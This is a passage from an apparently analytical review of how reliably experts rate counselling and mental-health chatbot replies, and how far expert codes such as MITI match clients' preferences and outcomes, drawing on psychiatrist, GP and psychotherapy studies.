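The psychiatrists also disagreed more where mistakes would be most dangerous. Their scores deviated from the average by 0.60 points on responses about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on responses about ADHD. They disagreed about as much on responses to hallucinations as on those about suicidal thoughts.

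In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone and tended to pass those that could not. Rater B worried about safe but cold answers that would make a person close the chat. Rater C wanted responses to respect the user's culture. On boundaries, Rater C gave high marks only when the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

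Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists understood the task and disagreed because they applied coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." If Jafari and colleagues are right, more calibration would mean pressing one of the psychiatrists to give up a defensible position, and the resulting agreement would partly reflect conformity.

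### Is the disagreement principled?

The interviews support this well for boundaries, where two psychiatrists held different views of what a chatbot owes its users. The statistics are weaker evidence than they seem. Jafari and colleagues point out that when Rater A gave a response 4 for boundaries, Rater C gave it 2 in 96% of cases. But Rater C gave 2 to 92% of all the responses, so C's score barely depended on A's. C's low scores probably also explain the negative alpha, because one rater who scores nearly everything far below the others can push alpha below zero even if the raters do not rank the responses in opposite orders. The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive.

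Some of the disagreement may come from the rubric, which was new. Level 2 for boundaries describes a response that gives no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, so it does not cover a response that only lacks the disclaimer. Level 4 requires a "clear role statement" but does not specify whether a referral to a professional can imply one. A sentence in the instructions could have settled how to score such cases, as MITI's rules do for its own disputed cases, but the psychiatrists would still have disagreed about what chatbots should do.

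Jafari and colleagues also interpret the harm scores in a way that contradicts their printed rubric, in which a 5 means no foreseeable harm. They read Rater C's high averages, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, as signs that C saw the most harm, and they cite this as evidence of a coherent, demanding outlook. Under the printed rubric, these scores mean that C saw the least harm. Either the interpretation is wrong or C used the scale backwards, which would be ordinary measurement error.

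Restricted range could also have lowered the figures. If nearly all the responses are about equally good, the ICC can be low even when the experts' scores are close, because there is little real variation between responses for it to detect. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters tracked how far chatbots came to recognise a simulated user's delusions, with an overall ICC of 0.82. For four models that never moved off the lowest stage, alpha was negative, although the raters agreed most on these models. Any two of the psychiatrists, however, gave identical scores in only 32% to 38% of comparisons, so restricted range may have made their agreement look worse than it was, but it cannot account for all the disagreement.

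Differences in how strictly the raters scored cannot explain all of their disagreement. Strictness matters a great deal for boundaries and empathy, where the raters' averages were more than a point apart. But on active listening, the averages were within 0.40 of one another and the intraclass correlation (ICC) was still only 0.295.

The small panel is a more serious problem. Only one psychiatrist represented each supposed philosophy, so readers cannot tell whether the ratings reflect the philosophy or the person. Each psychiatrist also scored each response only once, so we don't know whether they would have given the same scores a month later. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, which makes it unlikely that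 the original three were unusual. But the poll does not show how far those psychiatrists would have agreed after training on a clearer rubric.

*VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a safety test for mental health chatbots, reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among calibrated clinicians who rated the same simulated conversations, after the test's developers had narrowed the rubric's questions and arranged them in a fixed flow. This result counts against a general claim that clinicians cannot agree about the safety of AI replies. It does not refute Jafari and colleagues, because the Stanford study used different conversations and questions. They rightly call their own result an existence proof that needs replication with other panels.

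Even when calibration succeeds, coders' scores may not reflect what help-seekers prefer. Coders can agree because they follow a manual that fixes the answer to a disputed question in advance, such as whether every reply needs a disclaimer. They will then all give the same score, even if a help-seeker finds the disclaimer cold and disagrees.

### What averaging fixes and what it hides

Kiuchi and colleagues averaged ratings from many experts rather than training a few. They recruited 15 Japanese counselling experts, 11 of whom had at least ten years' experience. The experts read 18 complete sessions in which one AI system played the counsellor and another played the client. They scored four qualities adapted from the MITI 4 global ratings, plus overall quality, but did not count behaviours or meet to align their scoring. Each transcript received 8 to 10 sets of ratings.

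A single expert's scores were about as unreliable as a single psychiatrist's. The ICC was 0.20 to 0.26 for Cultivating Change Talk, Partnership, Empathy and overall quality, and 0.03 for Softening Sustain Talk. Agreement on Softening Sustain Talk was so low partly because the counsellor had hardly any sustain talk to soften. The experts found the simulated clients compliant and repetitive, with little resistance.

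Averaging helps because one expert's quirks tend to cancel another's. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k comparable raters has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The table applies the formula to a single-rater reliability of 0.25. The last column applies the attenuation formula to the result, again with a reliability of 0.60 for help-seekers' ratings.

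| Experts averaged | Reliability of the average | Highest correlation to expect with preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Kiuchi and colleagues report averaged reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84 for four of the scales and 0.30 for Softening Sustain Talk. These values are consistent with averaging about 15 raters, but no transcript had more than ten. For nine raters, the formula gives roughly 0.69 to 0.76 for the four scales and 0.22 for Softening Sustain Talk. Kiuchi and colleagues caution that the averaged figures do not directly measure the reliability of each transcript's mean rating.

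The experts' average scores still distinguished better sessions from worse ones. In one comparison, GPT-4-turbo played the counsellor with either a minimal instruction or a structured prompt that required two reflections before each question. The structured prompt raised the mean Partnership score from 2.09 to 3.20 and the mean Empathy score from 2.19 to 3.12. Each expert had scored every version for a given client, so differences in how strictly the experts scored had little effect on the comparison.

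Even if a panel of nine experts tracks help-seekers' preferences well, one expert's labels may not. Developers can therefore misuse this result, because a training set often has only one or two labels per reply. The number of experts needed rises steeply as agreement falls. To reach a reliability of 0.75, a developer would need 9 experts if single-rater reliability is 0.25, but about 32 at the Stanford study's figure for boundaries and 97 at the Japanese study's figure for Softening Sustain Talk.

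The formula treats raters as interchangeable and their differences as noise. If raters hold different standards, a larger panel makes the average more stable but does not resolve the conflict. A response that one expert scores 5 and another scores 1 gets the same average as a response that both score 3, although the first might delight some help-seekers and drive others away. The average also depends on who is on the panel. A panel made up mostly of psychiatrists like Rater C would reward disclaimers, and the high reliability of its mean would not reveal this.

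### CounselBench and the advantage of direct comparison

Experts agreed far more in *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues took 100 questions on 20 topics from CounselChat, the site where counsellors answer the public. For each question, they collected answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, plus the most upvoted answer from a human counsellor. They hired 100 mental health professionals through Upwork. Each professional saw five questions with all four answers side by side, in random order and without knowing the sources. Five professionals rated each answer, producing 2,000 evaluations.

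Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 for overall quality, 0.83 for empathy, 0.82 for specificity, 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.72 for toxicity. These are averages over questions, each with only four answers, and are not directly comparable with the Stanford ICCs. Agreement was also easier to reach because the answers differed widely in quality and the professionals could compare them directly. Llama 3.3 averaged 4.29 out of 5 for overall quality, GPT-4 3.28, Gemini 3.26 and the human counsellors 2.60. Experts can probably agree that one answer is much better than another while disagreeing about what score each deserves.

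They agreed much less about particular sentences. Li and colleagues asked the professionals to copy out any text that gave improper medical advice, was factually wrong or was toxic. In the published counts, added together, two or more professionals picked the same sentence in only 14% of cases for medical advice, 23% for factual errors and 25% for toxicity. Some mismatches arose because people paraphrased instead of copying. Professionals with one to three years' experience also rated the same 64 answers higher for empathy, at 3.58 on average, than those with more than ten years, at 2.97.

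CounselChat readers had voted the human answers above other human answers without seeing the models' versions, so the human answers' low scores do not show that experts and the public disagree. The scores do suggest that upvotes on an old forum only weakly predict how an answer will score against AI replies.

Language-model judges can give consistent ratings, but they are often more lenient than experts. Most of the judges that Li and colleagues tried gave higher ratings than the professionals and missed nearly all the sentences that at least two professionals had called toxic. Kiuchi and colleagues found the same leniency in four newer systems, which scored overall quality between 1.17 and 1.93 points above the expert panel. Some of these systems gave almost identical scores each time they rated a transcript, with ICCs as high as 0.96. This shows only that their standard is stable, and it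 may not match the experts' standard or the help-seeker's.

### Which codes do experts agree on?

Raters agree most easily when they look for a defined event. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, the raters reached an ICC of 0.84 on when a model first described the problem in clinical terms, but only 0.62 on a broader score for education. The implementation trial that dropped MITI's global ratings and kept its behaviour counts fits this pattern. Defined categories can still be hard to apply, however. The labels that Welivita and Pu's counsellors tended to confuse depend on what the other person meant or had agreed to.

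Agreement on empathy varied with who rated it and how. Trained coders reached 0.60, the Stanford psychiatrists 0.20, and the CounselBench professionals an alpha of 0.83 when they compared four contrasting answers. Developers therefore need to know how experts produced an empathy rating. In these studies, ratings of what a chatbot ought to do, such as whether it must state its limits, are the least reliable unless a manual settles the question beforehand. Codes for responding to resistance are almost useless on transcripts that contain no resistance.

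For training data, the rating format matters as much as the choice of code. A score from 1 to 5 by one briefly instructed clinician is a poor label for a reply. Judgements are likely to be more reliable when several experts choose between two replies to the same message, and preference training uses this kind of comparison. However, the CounselBench figures come from answers that differed greatly, and experts may find it much harder to tell apart two drafts from the same model.

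## In human counselling, do expert ratings match what clients report?

Researchers can test expert codes by having coders score a recorded counselling session, asking the client about the same session, and correlating the two sets of scores. Published tests of this kind appear to be very rare for MI. Research on medical consultations and on empathy in psychotherapy mostly points to a positive but weak relationship between expert and client ratings.

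### Client questionnaires about MI

*Measuring Client Perceptions of Motivational Interviewing* (2013) calls the client's view of how a counsellor uses motivational interviewing (MI) an "untapped area of assessment" and presents a questionnaire for it, the Client Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing (CEMI). Clients rate how much the counsellor did what each item describes, from 1 (never) to 4 (a great deal). Some items describe good MI in everyday words, such as acting as a partner in the client's behaviour change, and others describe failures, such as focusing on the client's weakness. The items form a technical and a relational subscale. *Measuring a motivational interviewing practice orientation in criminal justice practitioners* describes a version for people on probation, which researchers validated with 485 of them. They tested whether the items formed the expected subscales and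 gave consistent answers, so the results do not show that clients and coders agree.

The most direct comparison comes from Madson, Villarosa and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Validity of the Client Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Scale*. The clients were 137 college students who had completed a brief motivational intervention about their drinking. Observers gave a global rating of the counsellor's MI spirit, the attitude that MI calls for, and counted MI-adherent and MI-non-adherent behaviours. These codes correlated with the students' CEMI scores in the expected directions, but none of the correlations was statistically significant.

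If observers coded all 137 sessions, any correlation above about 0.17 would have passed the usual significance test, so those correlations were probably all smaller than that. The true values could be as high as about 0.33, but a strong relationship is unlikely. The correlations may also have been low because the sessions varied little, since counsellors who deliver the same brief intervention tend to behave similarly.

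The CEMI did relate to other questionnaires. Higher scores on its technical subscale went with higher scores on all three parts of the Working Alliance Inventory, which covers agreement on goals, agreement on tasks and the personal bond with the counsellor. The relational subscale predicted only agreement on goals. Since the students presumably answered both questionnaires, a general liking for the counsellor could have raised both scores, but it would not have raised an observer's codes in the same way.

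Interviews suggest that clients notice some of what MI coders look for. Addiction Counselor CE's *Client experiences of motivational interviewing* (2016), a course page summarising a qualitative study of substance abuse treatment, lists a non-confrontational approach and affirmation among the things clients found important. Both have counterparts in MITI. But clients who value affirmation may not be more satisfied with sessions in which a coder counts more of it.

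Some trials have collected codes and client ratings without comparing them. In *A pilot study comparing in-person and web-based motivational interviewing* (Osilla, Paddock and colleagues, 2015), 159 people with a first drink-driving offence received the usual programme alone, with MI from a counsellor, or with web-based MI. Coders scored the in-person sessions with MITI 3.1, and participants filled in a satisfaction survey straight after their first session. The survey included an item on whether the programme respected that any change was up to them, which is close to what MITI 3.1 coders rate as Autonomy/Support. But the analysis plan compares average satisfaction between the three groups and does not pair clients' answers with the codes for their own sessions.

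Such a pairing would have relied on unreliable codes. Osilla and colleagues had two coders score the same ten sessions and checked whether they placed each session on the same side of the line between beginning proficiency and competence. For Empathy, the adjusted kappa was 0, meaning the coders agreed on only half the sessions. Participants rated both forms of MI above the usual programme, but that programme consisted of group sessions, classes and 12-step meetings, so the result may reflect a preference for individual attention. It does not show that clients preferred the sessions that coders scored highly.

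Philippot, Ibanez and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the gap*, describe a trial that could provide a further comparison of expert ratings with client reports. Physiotherapists in Brussels will counsel adolescents with depression about physical activity. The researchers plan to assess how faithfully the physiotherapists follow MI principles, and they list the Client Perception of Motivational Interviewing scale among their measures. They expect results in July 2027. The trial will allow this comparison only if independent coders score the sessions. Even then, only about 30 of the 60 participants will receive the counselling during the trial, and a sample of that size would miss a true correlation below about 0.36 more than half the time.

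Dialogue researchers have begun to measure fidelity with client questionnaires. *DREAM*, which presents an MI dialogue agent, treats a conversation as respecting MI principles if the user's CEMI score is above 2.5, the midpoint of the scale. Madson and colleagues' results give little support for reading the score that way. The score is more useful as a record of what users experienced. For example, users gave the new agent 2.19 for focusing on their weakness, compared with 1.62 for the baseline system. A developer could not have seen this difference from reflection ratios alone.

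### Patients and trained raters in GP consultations

The comparison is better documented in medicine, although the raters used a different scheme. In *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016) filmed appointments with general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors of the English health service. Immediately afterwards, each patient rated the doctor from "very poor" to "very good" on seven items, including listening, explaining and taking problems seriously, and the researchers converted the answers to a score from 0 to 100. Four doctors with experience teaching communication skills then watched the recordings and scored each consultation in 12 areas, such as gathering information and building the relationship, for a total between 0 and 10. Like MITI, their scheme measures how closely a practitioner's behaviour follows professional norms.

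Dissatisfied patients were hard to find, since 94% of patients in the national survey rated their GP as good or very good on every communication question. Burt and colleagues therefore recruited from practices with low survey scores and collected 529 questionnaires. From these they chose 56 consultations. Half had the lowest patient scores, and the other half were chosen at random from those the patient had rated "good" or "very good" on every question.

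The correlation between the patients' scores and the raters' average was 0.29, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Correcting for the raters' imperfect reliability raised it to 0.33. The four raters' average had a reliability of 0.77, and the published variances imply about 0.46 for a single rater. Choosing so many dissatisfied patients probably raised the correlation above what it would be in ordinary practice, but Burt and colleagues note that the least confident doctors may have declined to be filmed, which could have lowered it.

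The table divides the consultations into thirds by the raters' scores. A patient score below 75 means the patient gave at least one answer worse than "good".

| Raters' score | Patient score below 75 | Patient score 75 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 11 | 8 |
| Middle third | 4 | 15 |
| Highest third | 3 | 15 |

Patients usually agreed with the raters about good consultations but were divided about poor ones. In *Rating communication in GP consultations*, a conference abstract on the same study, Abel, Burt and colleagues call patient ratings "specific but not sensitive" measures of poor communication. If the third of consultations that the raters scored lowest counts as poor, patients marked down 11 of the 19 poor consultations (58%) and did not mark down 30 of the other 37 (81%).

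This reading of the table takes the raters as the standard. Burt and colleagues say they do not consider raters more competent judges than patients, and in a study of preference the standard has to be the patient's view. Of the 18 less satisfied patients, 7 had consultations that the raters placed in the middle or highest third. A developer who kept only the conversations in those two groups would have kept 39% of the ones that patients had marked down.

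A correlation can also be turned into the question that matters for preference training, which is how often two measures pick the same winner from a pair. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve with correlation r, the probability would be

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

A correlation of 0.29 corresponds to about 59% agreement, compared with 50% by chance. With one rater instead of four, the expected correlation would fall to about 0.22 and the agreement to 57%. These figures are rough, because the patients' scores were heavily skewed and each patient judged a single consultation rather than comparing two.

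Burt and colleagues cite two earlier studies of GPs in training, and the results are no more encouraging. One found no association, but its sample was only 19, and the other found a weak to moderate association.

Burt and colleagues argue that patients' ratings become much more informative when there are many of them, and illustrate this with a simulation of 100 doctors. Each simulated patient gave their doctor a random score between the raters' score for that doctor and 100. The correlation between patients' and raters' scores was weak with one patient per doctor, but rose to 0.97 with 30.

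The simulation's result follows from its design. If a weak doctor's floor is 20 and a strong doctor's floor is 80, their patients' scores will average about 60 and 90, and enough ratings will show the difference. Burt and colleagues present the simulation as illustrative, but also write that it confirmed that enough patient scores will correlate strongly with raters' evaluations. It cannot confirm this, because it assumes that patients' average scores follow the raters' standard. Real patients might share a concern that raters ignore, and averaging more of their scores would then make the disagreement clearer.

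### Clinicians' ratings of themselves

*Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* (Hoffstädt, Stouthard and colleagues, 2020) compared patients' and oncologists' ratings of the empathy the oncologist had shown in 41 consultations with women who had incurable breast cancer. On a scale from 0 to 100, patients rated the oncologists' empathy at 85 on average, while oncologists rated their own at 62. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.12 and was not statistically significant. The oncologists were experts, but they were not independent coders because they were rating themselves.

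Women who perceived more empathy from their oncologists were less anxious and distressed after the consultation and more satisfied with the communication. The oncologists' ratings of their own empathy predicted none of these outcomes. The women also reported all the outcomes, so their general mood may explain some of the association. Hoffstädt and colleagues suggest that seriously ill patients may rate leniently out of loyalty and trust, while oncologists who feel uneasy about discussing death may judge themselves harshly.

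Clinicians do not always underrate themselves. Hoffstädt and colleagues cite a large hospital study in which 78% of clinicians, but only 54% of patients, believed medical encounters contained enough empathy. The low correlation in the cancer study is therefore a reason to distrust clinicians' self-assessments, but it is not evidence about trained coders, who listen to someone else's session and follow a manual.

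### Empathy ratings in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy researchers have used three kinds of rating to study empathy. Observers rate the empathy expressed in a recording, clients report the empathy they received, and therapists rate how far they felt in tune with the client. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 independent samples with 6,138 clients and found an average correlation of 0.28 between therapist empathy and therapy outcome (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). All three kinds of rating predicted outcome better than tests of empathic accuracy, in which therapists guess how clients would describe themselves.

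An earlier edition of the meta-analysis, *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011), gives the results for each kind of rater. It covers 59 samples and 3,599 clients.

| Measure of empathy | Mean correlation with outcome | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Client's rating | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observer's rating | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist's own rating | 0.20 | 11 |
| Empathic accuracy | 0.08 (not significant) | 5 |

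Clients' ratings predicted success best in the 2011 analysis, and Mad in America, a website that covers mental health research, reports the same order for the 2018 analysis. But the gap between clients and observers in 2011 was not statistically significant. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* (Vitinius, Tieden and colleagues, 2018) repeats a claim from earlier meta-analyses that patients' ratings predict success significantly better than observers' ratings, which is stronger than the 2011 figures support.

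Clients' ratings may also have had an advantage in predicting outcomes because the outcomes in the 2011 analysis included clients' satisfaction and their own ratings of progress. A client who feels warmly about the therapist is likely to rate empathy, satisfaction and progress highly. Elliott and colleagues note that empathy predicted such global measures slightly better than other outcome measures, and that satisfaction begins to overlap with empathy as a concept.

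The timing of clients' ratings can further strengthen their link with outcomes. Vitinius and colleagues surveyed former psychotherapy inpatients 10 to 38 months after discharge. Those whose depression had improved more remembered their therapists as more empathic (absolute rank correlation 0.24). Empathy may have helped them recover, but people who have recovered may also think better of their therapists.

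Client and observer ratings both predict outcome, but these correlations are too small to show that clients and observers largely agree. If one measure correlates with outcome at 0.32 and another at 0.25, the correlation between the two measures can mathematically lie anywhere from about −0.84 to almost 1. Researchers can find out how closely clients and observers agree only by comparing their ratings directly.

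Elliott and colleagues (2011) summarise old direct comparisons, mostly in words rather than figures. Different measures of empathy have generally correlated weakly with one another. A 1977 review found that ratings of session tapes correlated only moderately with the empathy clients perceived. In earlier reviews, therapists' own ratings correlated with neither clients' nor observers' ratings. These findings are consistent with the 0.29 in the GP study, though they come from different schemes and a different kind of conversation.

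### Why coders and clients disagree

In the GP study, correcting for noise in the experts' scores raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.33, so this noise explains only a small part of the gap. Noise in the patients' ratings is harder to estimate because each consultation has only one patient who can rate it.

The patients' questionnaire also had a ceiling effect. The most common score was the maximum of 100, which 21 of the 56 patients gave, so the questionnaire could not distinguish good consultations from excellent ones. The raters' median was 4.3 out of 10, and they scored no consultation above 6.8. But the ceiling effect alone does not explain why eight patients gave scores of 75 or more to consultations in the raters' lowest third. Those patients must either have thought well of the consultation or have been unwilling to criticise it.

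Burt and colleagues think unwillingness is the more likely reason. They cite interviews in which users of community mental health services avoided negative scores and made allowances for poor care, and in which surgical patients who felt dependent on their doctors reinterpreted their experiences positively. If the same thing happened in the GP study, the raters' scores may have matched patients' private opinions better than the correlation suggests. Burt and colleagues could not test this with their data, and the patients may simply have been content with consultations that fell short of the raters' standards. People who rate a chatbot have no doctor to offend, so politeness may affect their ratings less.

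Coders and clients also judge different amounts of material. MITI coders hear 20 minutes, and raters using some of the earliest empathy scales heard two to five minutes, while clients may draw on months of contact. However, raters in the GP study watched whole consultations and patients were asked about that day's appointment, so the use of excerpts cannot explain the remaining disagreement in that study. Patients' history with the doctor could still have affected their answers. Burt and colleagues also list the patient's health literacy and relationship with the practice as influences that an observer cannot see.

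A case in Elliott and colleagues' 2011 article shows how a client can know something a coder does not. A man with constant anxiety says he feels he is falling apart, the therapist reflects that he hardly knows himself any more, and he answers, "Yes! That's it." A coder would probably score the exchange highly for empathy. But over the first few sessions the man also kept suggesting that his early relationship with his parents had something to do with his problems, and the therapist, who was not inclined to look to the past, missed this. The client could have felt understood in one respect and ignored in another, and a coder who heard only the exchange about falling apart could not have known.

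Researchers can study such private reactions by playing the recording back to clients and asking what they experienced at each point. Elliott and colleagues call this method promising but time-consuming, and in 2011 they knew of no study that had used it to relate therapists' accuracy to outcome. The method would suit the question of preference well, because researchers could compare a client's judgement of a particular utterance with the code for the same utterance.

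Finally, experts and clients may be rating different things when they rate empathy. MITI coders must keep Empathy separate from warmth and support, but clients seem to separate them less cleanly. In the studies reviewed in 1977, most of which used a client questionnaire called the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, empathy correlated at 0.62 with the therapist's genuineness and at 0.53 with positive regard. Both figures are well above the 0.29 between patients and raters in the GP study. A client who reports high empathy may largely mean that the therapist was sincere and seemed to like them.

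Behaviour counts are an even weaker guide to received empathy. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) pooled 43 samples in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* and found virtually no relation between the presence of empathic reflections and the effectiveness of therapy, even though therapist empathy as a whole does predict outcome.

Differences in what clients and observers rate cannot fully explain the mismatch, because clients rate MI itself on the CEMI and their scores still did not correlate significantly with the observers' codes. Without better data on MI sessions, we cannot tell how much of that result comes from unreliable coding, how much from sessions being similar in quality, and how much from real disagreement. A larger study could separate these causes by including sessions of clearly different quality, having several coders score each one in full, and asking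 clients for their ratings in confidence.

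## Do expert-coded skills predict whether clients benefit?

Expert codes might predict benefit even if coders and clients often disagree, because people do not always like what helps them. If so, client preference would matter less. Researchers can test this with the many MI studies that coded sessions and then followed the clients for months.

Evidence that motivational interviewing (MI) works does not show that expert-coded skills predict whether clients benefit. A trial that compares MI with no counselling can find a benefit even if the clients of high-scoring counsellors do no better than the clients of low-scoring ones. A developer who ranks replies by their expert codes needs a comparison of these two groups of clients.

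### From skill to change talk to behaviour

*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* presents MI's technical and relational hypotheses as a causal chain from the counsellor's training, through what counsellor and client say in the session, to what the client does afterwards. As an example of the technical hypothesis, the counsellor might reflect a student's worry about blacking out, the student then says she wants to cut down on drinking, and over the next few months she does. Under the relational hypothesis, the counsellor's empathy and MI spirit are thought to affect the outcome directly.

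*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled the evidence for each link from 36 studies with 3,025 participants. About half of the samples concerned drinking, a third concerned other drugs, and the rest concerned behaviours such as gambling, diet and taking medication. The original researchers supplied raw correlations for 34 of the 36 studies, so unpublished null findings probably bias the results less than usual. The paper's term "MI-consistent" is broader than MITI's "MI-adherent" because it also includes open questions and reflections.

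In the last five rows of the table, a positive correlation means more drinking, drug use or other risky behaviour at follow-up, so MI theory predicts negative values for everything except sustain talk.

| Link | Pooled correlation | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of MI-consistent behaviours → amount of change talk | 0.55 | Yes |
| Number of MI-consistent behaviours → amount of sustain talk | 0.40 | Yes |
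| Number of MI-inconsistent behaviours → amount of sustain talk | 0.16 | Yes |
| Share of behaviours that are MI-consistent → share of change talk | 0.11 | Yes |
| Share of reflections that are complex → share of change talk | 0.05 | Yes |
| Reflections per question → share of change talk | 0.03 | No |
| Amount of change talk → risky behaviour | About 0 | No |
| Amount of sustain talk → risky behaviour | 0.19 | Yes |
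| Share of change talk → risky behaviour | −0.16 | Yes |
| Empathy rating → risky behaviour | −0.04 | No |
| MI Spirit rating → risky behaviour | −0.04 | No |

The correlation of 0.55 between skill and change talk is less impressive than it looks, because the same skills also went with more sustain talk. Magill and colleagues acknowledge that session length may explain part of both correlations, since longer sessions contain more of every behaviour. Using shares instead of counts corrects for this, and the correlation between skill and change talk then falls to 0.11.

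The meta-analysis found no significant relationship between the ratio of reflections to questions, for which the MITI manual gives a threshold, and the share of change talk. It therefore gives no reason to expect that raising a model's ratio, as the revisions in *PAIR-SAFE* did, would move people closer to changing.

If change talk were the only route from skill to outcome, the correlation between skill and outcome would be roughly the product of the two links, 0.11 × 0.16, or about 0.02. In a comparison of pairs, as with the GP ratings, the counsellor with the higher share of MI-consistent behaviour would have the client who improved more in just under 51% of cases. Noisy measurement weakens both links, but even if every measure had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for this would raise the product only to about 0.07. Magill and colleagues regard their results as support for the technical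 hypothesis, but they stress that the effects are small and conclude that more must be happening in sessions than the theory specifies.

The best predictors of outcome in the table are client statements, which MITI coders do not record. In *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019) found that subtypes of client change talk and sustain talk differ in how well they predict outcome.

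The null results for empathy and MI Spirit should be interpreted more cautiously. The therapists were trained and monitored in clinical trials, and they averaged 4.3 out of 5 for empathy and 4.2 for Spirit. With so few low scores, the studies had little chance of detecting the harm that a cold or domineering counsellor might do. Magill and colleagues therefore want researchers to test the relational hypothesis in ordinary services, where counsellors vary more.

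MI-inconsistent behaviour was also rare in these trials, yet Magill and colleagues call it harmful and advise trainers to eliminate it. They argue that it is linked to more sustain talk (0.16), which is linked to worse outcomes (0.19), but the product of these two figures is only 0.03. Sustain talk could also lead to MI-inconsistent behaviour, as when a counsellor starts warning and persuading a client who keeps defending their drinking.

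### What clients say after a reflection

Researchers can partly establish the order of events by looking at what the client says right after each counsellor statement. Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues (2016) did this in *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk* for 92 college students whose drinking had led to a mandatory counselling session. Coders applied MISC to 29,673 utterances, and the researchers checked whether each type of client statement followed each type of counsellor statement more often than expected by chance.

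Change talk and sustain talk were both more likely than chance after open questions, simple reflections and complex reflections. Both were less likely after closed questions and information, when students more often said something unrelated to their drinking. Only affirmations were followed by more change talk and less sustain talk. After an affirmation, the student's next statement was change talk 40% of the time, sustain talk 5% and neither 55%.

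The protocol itself prompted some of the sustain talk. One part of the session encouraged students to describe what they liked about alcohol, so a counsellor who followed the plan would have asked open questions that invited reasons to keep drinking. Apodaca and colleagues also note that the client's response likely depends on whether the counsellor reflects or asks about reasons to drink or reasons to change.

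*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* supports this with data from 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. Reflections about taking the medication usually led to change talk, while reflections about not taking it mainly led to sustain talk. When therapists asked about not taking it, the next statement was sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk 8% of the time. Affirmations and statements about the patient's control led to a neutral reply nine times out of ten, so the advantage of affirming seen among the students may not generalize.

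The ratios that developers use do not capture this difference. In the invented chat, "You open them and then you panic" is about what stops the woman from writing, whereas "you want Ana back in your life" gives her a reason to write, yet both count as reflections. A system that counts only reflections and questions misses direction, which MITI takes into account in its ratings for Cultivating Change Talk and Softening Sustain Talk.

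Also, when a client argues for change after a counsellor's reflection, the reflection may not be the cause. The client may already have been arguing for change, which gave the counsellor something favourable to reflect, and may well have continued without the reflection.

### Dutch telephone calls about exercise and diet

*Intervention Fidelity of Telephone Motivational Interviewing On Physical Activity, Fruit Intake* (Mesters, van Keulen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether coded counsellor behaviour directly predicted outcomes. The participants were Dutch adults aged 45 to 70 who fell short of at least two of three health guidelines, for physical activity, fruit intake and vegetable intake. Sixteen psychology or health sciences students, each with 18 hours of training in motivational interviewing, made the calls. Each participant was due to receive four calls, two about physical activity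 and two about fruit and vegetables.

The researchers drew a random sample of 409 recorded calls. Coders could score 336 of them, covering 232 participants, with MITI 3.0; the other recordings were faulty or of poor quality. Participants reported their physical activity and their fruit and vegetable intake by post at the start and at 47 weeks. On average, activity rose from 4.65 to 5.45 hours a week, fruit intake from 2.12 to 2.83 servings a day, and vegetable intake from 165 to 184 grams a day.

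For each outcome, Mesters and colleagues started with seven MITI measures and a long list of personal characteristics, then removed the weakest predictors one at a time. One MITI measure remained in each final model.

| Outcome | Surviving measure | Associated difference in improvement | Effect size (f²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | Share of MI-adherent responses | 0.3 hours a week more for each 10 percentage points | 0.02 |
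| Fruit | Share of MI-adherent responses | 0.2 servings a day more for each 10 percentage points | 0.03 |
| Vegetables | Spirit | 35 grams a day less for each point on the 5-point scale | 0.08 |

Empathy, open questions, complex reflections and the reflection-to-question ratio did not remain in any of the three. Spirit, the average of the ratings for evocation, collaboration and autonomy support, is meant to summarise how well the counsellor practises MI. Yet participants whose counsellors scored one point higher on spirit improved their vegetable intake by 35 grams less, a difference larger than the average gain of 19 grams.

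The two favourable results are the less certain ones. Both had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, while the vegetable result had a p-value below 0.001. Mesters and colleagues call for caution with p-values in the 0.01 to 0.05 range because they tested so many measures. The result for activity appeared only after they removed the Direction rating, which had predicted activity but on which coders agreed poorly (ICC 0.35). Mesters and colleagues call the fruit and vegetable effects medium-sized, but both are small by the cut-offs in their methods section, where medium starts at 0.15.

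Mesters and colleagues suggest that counsellors with a high Spirit score may have spent a 20-minute call exploring and never reached a plan. They also suggest that expert advice might have helped more with vegetables, which are harder to measure out than fruit because people eat them in mixed dishes. They have not checked either idea against the recordings. Removing predictors one by one tends to make the remaining ones look stronger than they are, so the vegetable result could be due to chance.

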